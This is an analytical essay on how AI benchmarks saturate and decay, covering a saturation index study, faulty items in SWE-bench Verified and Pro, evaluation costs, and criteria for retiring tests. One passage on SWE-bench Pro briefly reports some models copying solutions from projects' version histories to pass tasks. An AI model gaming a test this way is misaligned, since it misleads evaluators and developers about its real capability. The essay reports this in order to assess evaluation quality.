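The effect of age is weaker than its place at the top of the list suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. These percentages probably represent 9 of 21 benchmarks and 12 of 22, so the difference of 12 points has a standard error of about 15 and could easily be chance. The researchers report that it isn't statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls it suggestive rather than a law of benchmark ageing. The more striking result is that over two-fifths of the newest benchmarks were already saturated by the study's measure.

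Akhtar and colleagues think that age matters because developers keep optimising their models against the same fixed test. If so, heavily used benchmarks should saturate faster than neglected ones of the same age, but the study found no clear sign of this. After adjusting for age, the index correlated only 0.22 with a benchmark's citations and 0.05 with how often developers' reports used it, and neither correlation was significant. Citations are a crude measure of how hard developers try to raise a score, but the result counts against the explanation.

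A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models. A five-year-old test would be easy for today's best models even if no developer had seen it. The study can't separate these explanations, because it compares benchmarks at roughly one point in time instead of following each from its release.

The study may also underestimate the effect of age because of how it selected benchmarks. To be included, most had to appear in at least five reports from 2022 or later. A benchmark from 2018 that models had solved by 2020 would probably not have qualified, so the old benchmarks in the study were partly selected for having lasted.

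### Do larger tests last longer?

The link between test size and saturation is partly built into the index, because the number of items is part of its formula. Take the scores of 92% and 89% again and change only the size of the test:

| Items | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | Very high |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | High |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | Moderate |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | Low |

The models' scores are no further apart on the largest test than on the smallest. If the typical gap between top models were the same on benchmarks of every size, larger benchmarks would still be rated as less saturated.

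Larger tests measure small differences more precisely, so this isn't just an artifact of the formula. Adding items to a test is good advice, but it already follows from how standard errors are calculated, and the study adds little evidence for it. The researchers could repeat the regression with an index that ignores the number of items to test whether large benchmarks also keep models' scores further apart.

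Making a test bigger also won't help once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. With a hundred thousand school arithmetic problems, you could detect a tiny difference between two frontier models, but that difference might come mostly from careless mistakes and wrong answer keys.

### Four private benchmarks are too few

Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "Myth busting" in their conference slides and say that they have no protective effect. The evidence is much weaker than they imply, because the latest version of their paper counts only four private benchmarks and the version in the conference proceedings counts eight.

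The study's four private benchmarks are too few to support a general claim about privacy in either direction. Even if hiding the items halved the share of saturated benchmarks, from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about one time in four, and the private and public groups would look alike. The best possible result for privacy, with all 29 saturated benchmarks being public, would also have been inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a split like that about 6% of the time. The study also compared the whole range of index values, which helps a little.

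The conclusion may still be right, since the mostly private FrontierMath Tier 4 is nearly solved too. But private sets are meant to prevent inflated scores, and the index doesn't measure inflation. If a leak raised every model's score by 5 points, the gap between first and fifth would stay the same and the index would hardly change.

A benchmark could look less saturated if its answers leaked to some models more than others. Suppose the leading model in the example had seen some of the answers and scored 97% instead of 92%, while the fifth-ranked model stayed at 89%. The index would fall from 0.85 to 0.20, and the benchmark's rating would change from high saturation to low.

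In the study, the 40 benchmarks with documented problems were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also about 21 months older on average. The problems included contamination, wrong labels, ambiguous items and unstable test setups. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of contamination.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions, and score 26 benchmarks on the precautions they take. Longevity is one of the five areas they score. They give a severity of 0.8 out of 1 to the risk that developers can run a test as often as they like. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which they estimate makes the problem 70% less likely, so it earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande has no such restriction and earns none.

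These ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has checked them against how long benchmarks lasted. When five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. A benchmark could also get the top score for secrecy in these ratings and still be highly saturated on Akhtar and colleagues' index, without either study being wrong.

### Expert-written items

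Expert curation is the one design choice that seems to help. Akhtar and colleagues compared 24 benchmarks written by experts with 18 written by crowdworkers, who are paid small sums for short online tasks. The crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older. Among benchmarks of similar age, the expert-written ones were still less saturated, and they name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that have lasted.

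Expert authorship could plausibly help, because a specialist can write questions that few people can answer. But the benefit would then come from the questions' difficulty, and easy questions written by an expert would have no advantage. The paper includes two counterexamples, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, both of which it classifies as expert-written. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, and the scores and item count that the paper lists for GPQA Diamond give an index of about 0.80.

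BIG-Bench Hard is a doubtful success. Kazemi and colleagues reported that the best models had passed 90% on it by early 2025 and that developers had largely stopped using it. When developers stop submitting new models to a leaderboard, the gaps between the old models' scores remain, so the saturation index stays low. A benchmark can therefore look unsaturated because nobody tests the best models on it any more. The researchers admit that many leaderboards are out of date.

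Faulty items can have a similar effect. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which uses a different set of measures, scores the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test, at 0.48 for resistance to saturation and the telecom part at only 0.11. The paper attributes the airline part's higher score to its complicated booking and refund rules. But Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of the airline tasks, and the agents' scores rose sharply without them, so some of that resistance may come from wrong answer keys. The gap between the two parts also shows that a single figure for a whole benchmark can hide large differences in how its parts age.

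### Ties far below a perfect score

The index also counts ties at scores far below the maximum. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) plotted the index against each benchmark's top score. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated.

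Majumdar argues that some tasks have a ceiling below 100% because the prompt doesn't determine the right answer. Two readers may want different things from the same story, and no model can satisfy both. Supplying the missing information raises the ceiling when that information exists, as in a question about a document the model hasn't seen, but nothing raises it when the answer is a matter of taste. On this view, models tied at 70% on a writing test may have no more room to improve than models tied at 99% in arithmetic.

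That may be true of writing, but top models can also tie at a low score for other reasons. In the study, the top models on LiveBench were clustered around 79%, although a program could check every answer. On GPQA Diamond, the best score in the study was 87.7%, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 later reached 94.1%. Song and Park criticise the method because comparing leaderboard scores can show that the top models are tied, but not what in the dataset caused the tie.

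A tie at the top also matters less to some users than to others. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tests knowledge of Taiwan, and the items in one part were chosen so that the models available in August would score between about 47% and 75%. By mid-October, 22 of 108 models had scored above that range. But the scores were still spread from 0% to 91.6%, and they spanned 66 points even among models that answered in the required format. Someone choosing a small model to run on a laptop could still use this test long after the five best models had tied.

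### What the study left out

Difficulty at launch is the most obvious possible reason for a benchmark's long life, but the study didn't test it. The researchers recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper but left it out of the regression. Their two published examples suggest that harder benchmarks may last longer. The best score was 6.9% on the mathematics problems behind MATH-500 when they came out in 2021, and 38.8% on GPQA when it came out in 2023. Both were highly saturated by late 2025, so the one with the lower initial score had about two and a half more years of use. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and a low first score can also come from adversarial filtering or wrong answer keys.

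Akhtar and colleagues also recommend regular updates, and suggest that changing or very broad benchmarks resist saturation. Their examples are Dynabench, BIG-Bench and HELM, but none of these is among the 60 benchmarks they studied. They excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked adequate leaderboard data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which add new questions, are among the 60. Both are highly saturated, though their updates may still have reduced score inflation.

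Better evidence would come from tracking benchmarks from their release and recording when the top models first became indistinguishable. Researchers would need to test the leading models under the same conditions every few months, even after developers lost interest. They could then compare lifetimes directly, including those of abandoned benchmarks.

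## What does upkeep cost, and when should a benchmark be retired?

A benchmark that starts out hard may last longer, but someone has to pay for its items, check them, test each new model on them and eventually replace them. Checking alone can be expensive. To make SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 coding tasks and kept 500, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). That is 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every task kept. If each review took an hour and a developer cost $100 an hour, checking would have cost about $1,000 per task kept, even though the tasks came free from public software projects.

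### Computing and retesting

Paying authors and reviewers is mostly a one-off cost, but the evaluator pays for computing again with every new model. Running version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $8,708, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The model wrote 260 million tokens, which account for about $5,200 of the bill at its list price. The model's average cost per task rose from $5.98 to $10.04 with version 5, which gives more weight to long tasks that models work through as agents. Version 5 needs about 6,400 attempts per model, based on the number of items and repeats that Artificial Analysis lists.

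After any change to a test or its harness, the evaluator has to decide whether to rerun older models. At $8,708 each, ten reruns would cost about $87,000. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a cheaper compromise. After a major harness upgrade in February 2026 improved scores significantly, Epoch AI retested only key models, and its default chart now leaves out all earlier results. Changing only the grading costs much less if the evaluator has kept the models' answers. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on the physics test CritPt v2 after the test's creators made the grading more robust.

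Language models that act as graders need replacing too. Artificial Analysis changed two of its graders in the first half of 2026 because Google had deprecated the old ones. A new grader may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, so the evaluator has to check that scores haven't shifted.

### Will harder items keep getting more expensive?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that they will, because only a small group of experts can write items that the best models fail. In their model, a benchmark score has three parts:

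score = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic error such as inflation from a leak, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, which here means only how well its items separate the best models. As B falls, the noise grows and the score becomes less informative.

Each item contributes to B according to its weight ω, its difficulty θ and its exposure z, which runs from 0 for a fresh item to 1 for one that developers have fully leaked or tuned to:

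B = Σ ω φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

The ability of the best models is c, and φ is largest when an item's difficulty equals that ability. Esposito and Zhang leave the exact shape of φ open. With the Rasch information formula, P(1 − P), a test of 80 easy items (difficulty 0) and 20 hard ones (difficulty 3) would age like this:

| Ability of the best models | Contribution of the easy items | Contribution of the hard items | Hard items' share |
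|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 80% |

By the time the few hard items provide most of the test's information, it provides little information overall. To keep B constant, the makers have to add as much validity each year as the test loses. If faster progress doubles the yearly loss, they have to add twice as much. Under the model's assumptions, each new item also costs more than the last because it has to be harder.

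In the model, private makers also spend too little, because they receive only part of the benefit. If the benefit of a test grows with the square root of the money spent on it, a maker that captures half the benefit will spend only a quarter of what would be best for everyone.

The rising cost per item is an assumption of the model. Esposito and Zhang support it with pay data for more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals on micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. These workers earned on average 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those doing the hardest and most specialised work earned 35–50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

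This is decent evidence that difficult evaluation work pays better. We can't infer much from it about how fast the cost of benchmark items is rising, because the data compare tasks of different difficulty and don't follow prices as models improve. The data also mix training work with test writing, and the paper gives no cost per item. A premium of 50% an hour would be easy to afford. The larger expense probably comes from experts needing more hours per item and from more of their items turning out to be too easy. For example, models solved 98 of the 100 Leipzig questions within weeks.

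Some costs may fall, though, since open problems need no author and models now do much of the checking.

### Rebuilding the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index shows what regular upkeep involves. Artificial Analysis launched version 4 in January 2026 and changed its tests only once before September. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable while developers released major models. It then released three new versions in eight weeks. The first, on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it. The last was version 5, on 27 October, which Artificial Analysis describes as its biggest upgrade since January:

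| Change | Tests |
|---|---|
| Removed | GDPval-AA (office work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) |
| Added | FrontierCode 2.0 (132 private coding tasks) and Terminal-Bench-Science (70 research tasks) |
| Replaced | Humanity's Last Exam by HLE-Diamond, and CritPt by 40 hard problems from its second version |
| Cleaned | AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge |
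| Kept | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

When Artificial Analysis cleaned up AA-Omniscience, it cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed the questions that models had saturated and the 600 it had published, revised ambiguous or faulty ones, and added some new ones. The average score on the test's main measure fell by only 2 points, so the new version costs less to run but isn't much harder.

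FrontierCode 2.0 grades each change to a software project on whether a maintainer would merge it. A change can pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found for SWE-bench Verified.

Benchmarks with private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 45% in the previous version as Artificial Analysis listed it in September. FrontierCode 2.0, with a weight of 15%, accounts for the whole increase. The new physics problems are also private, but the old CritPt already counted towards the 45% because its answers were secret.

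### Why did the open-weight gap grow?

The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with version 5. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, scored 58 on both versions, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, fell from 55 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*) to 46. Neither model had changed, so the extra 9 points must come from the new tests, weights and grading.

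The published scores show where the 12 points come from. Kimi K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode 2.0 result comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
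| CritPt v2, hard problems | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | about 0.5 points |

The four new or replaced tests produce nearly the whole gap. If they made up a quarter of the index instead of half, and the other five tests kept their present proportions to each other, the gap would be only 6 or 7 points. Both weightings would be defensible, so the 12-point gap reflects this mix of tests as much as the models.

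Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap is more likely to come from a real weakness in science and specialist knowledge than from leaks that inflated its old score. The private tests now prevent such leaks, but the two public tests in the table, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, contribute more to the gap than the two private ones. Terminal-Bench-Science is new, so models have had little chance to train on it. But HLE-Diamond is based on questions that have been public since 2025, and it has the widest gap of all.

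Other open-weight models also lost ground. In September GLM-5.3 scored 44, according to a post by Artificial Analysis archived by The Code, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. On version 5 they scored 32 and 57, so the gap between them grew from 9 points to 25. The 3-point gap was very recent, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out four days before version 5. Anyone who compared the September and October headlines would have seen open-weight models nearly catch up and then fall far behind within a week.

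### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that when OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, it planned to use such tests to judge whether its models could act autonomously in dangerous ways. A misleading score could therefore affect safety decisions as well as marketing. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

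It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that gave the function another name failed.
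- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also covered two others.
- The other 7 tasks had various faults.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved consistently. If the faults in all 82 tasks made correct repairs fail, a perfect model would score at most 83.6%.

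Yet Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 95.5% a few months later, so it must have passed about 60 of the 82. The model may have inferred some of the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have memorized the original repairs during training. OpenAI had already seen signs of memorization in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 referred in its reasoning to the software release that had introduced it.

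OpenAI then looked for the same problem in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by having GPT-5 question each model about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to recite the repair. Because GPT-5 had seen the answers, a second model checked the clearest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

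This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much their scores were inflated, because OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recite, and a model that can recite a repair might also have been able to work it out. The faulty tests alone were enough reason to stop using the benchmark to compare the best models.

Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, rejects the general argument that public data makes such tests invalid. He points out that models scored close to 0% on them at first, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorised the answers (Press, 2026). That is a good point about early models, which had also trained on public code. But it doesn't rule out inflated scores in later models, which may have seen the tasks more often and are better at using memorised material.

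### The replacement lasted less than five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes another audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 of them broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

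Most of the faults make correct work fail, as in SWE-bench Verified, but some tests are so lax that incomplete work passes. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Its author reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

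OpenAI could have avoided this reversal by auditing a random sample of SWE-bench Pro before recommending it. It had already checked for contamination and found less than in SWE-bench Verified, but a benchmark with little contamination can still have faulty grading.

One company's decision also doesn't retire a public benchmark. Anthropic was still publishing SWE-bench Verified scores in June, and Epoch AI keeps its results online under the label "Flawed". OpenAI has good evidence for both of its decisions, but it competes on these tests, and a developer could drop a test because it is falling behind on it.

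### When to stop ranking models with a test

Esposito and Zhang list the timing of retirement among the ways in which a benchmark's owner can influence how AI progress looks. Owners can limit this by publishing their criteria before they know which models the decision will favour. These are reasonable ones:

| If this happens | The owner should |
|---|---|
| The five best models are too close to separate at two reviews in a row, and the best is near the noise ceiling | Stop ranking the best models with the test, but keep it for weaker ones |
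| Faulty items could explain half of the best model's failures | Suspend the ranking, audit all the items or a random sample, and rescore the models |
| Models do clearly better on old items than on new ones of equal difficulty | Stop using the old items to compare any models that may have seen them |
| Developers have used up a fixed number of submissions to a hidden set | Replace the hidden set |

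The first criterion requires a score near the ceiling because models that tie at 30% may separate again later. The second can be written as a formula. If a share e of the items is faulty, faults could explain half of the failures once the best score reaches

1 − 2e

For MMLU, where e is about 6.5%, this gives a limit of 87%, which is roughly where scores levelled off in 2024. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit gives a limit of 67%, which scores had passed well before the audit. Epoch AI's earlier estimate would have given a limit between 80% and 90%. The criterion therefore works only if someone audits the items early, while scores are still low.

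A saturated test can still show whether a new model has lost an old skill. A random sample of 100 items is enough to detect a fall from 98% to 90%, so this check costs little. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, an instruction-following test, from its index in June but still runs it on new models. It also runs all 70 CritPt problems, including the 30 that don't count towards the index. If the old items have leaked, the model may have memorized the answers, so a high score is weak evidence that the skill remains. A sudden low score is still worth investigating.

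A saturated test also remains useful for choosing among small or cheap models that don't yet score near the maximum. This doesn't hold for leaked tests, because a small model may have trained on the same answers as a large one. Faulty items should be removed from both kinds of test, since every evaluator pays to run them.

Fixed review dates, such as one each quarter, would stop an owner from timing a change around a particular model's release. In some subjects, though, a benchmark can saturate between quarterly reviews. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one security firm's agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. For tests like these, the owner should have a replacement written and audited before the old test saturates, and run both on several models while their scores on the old one still differ.
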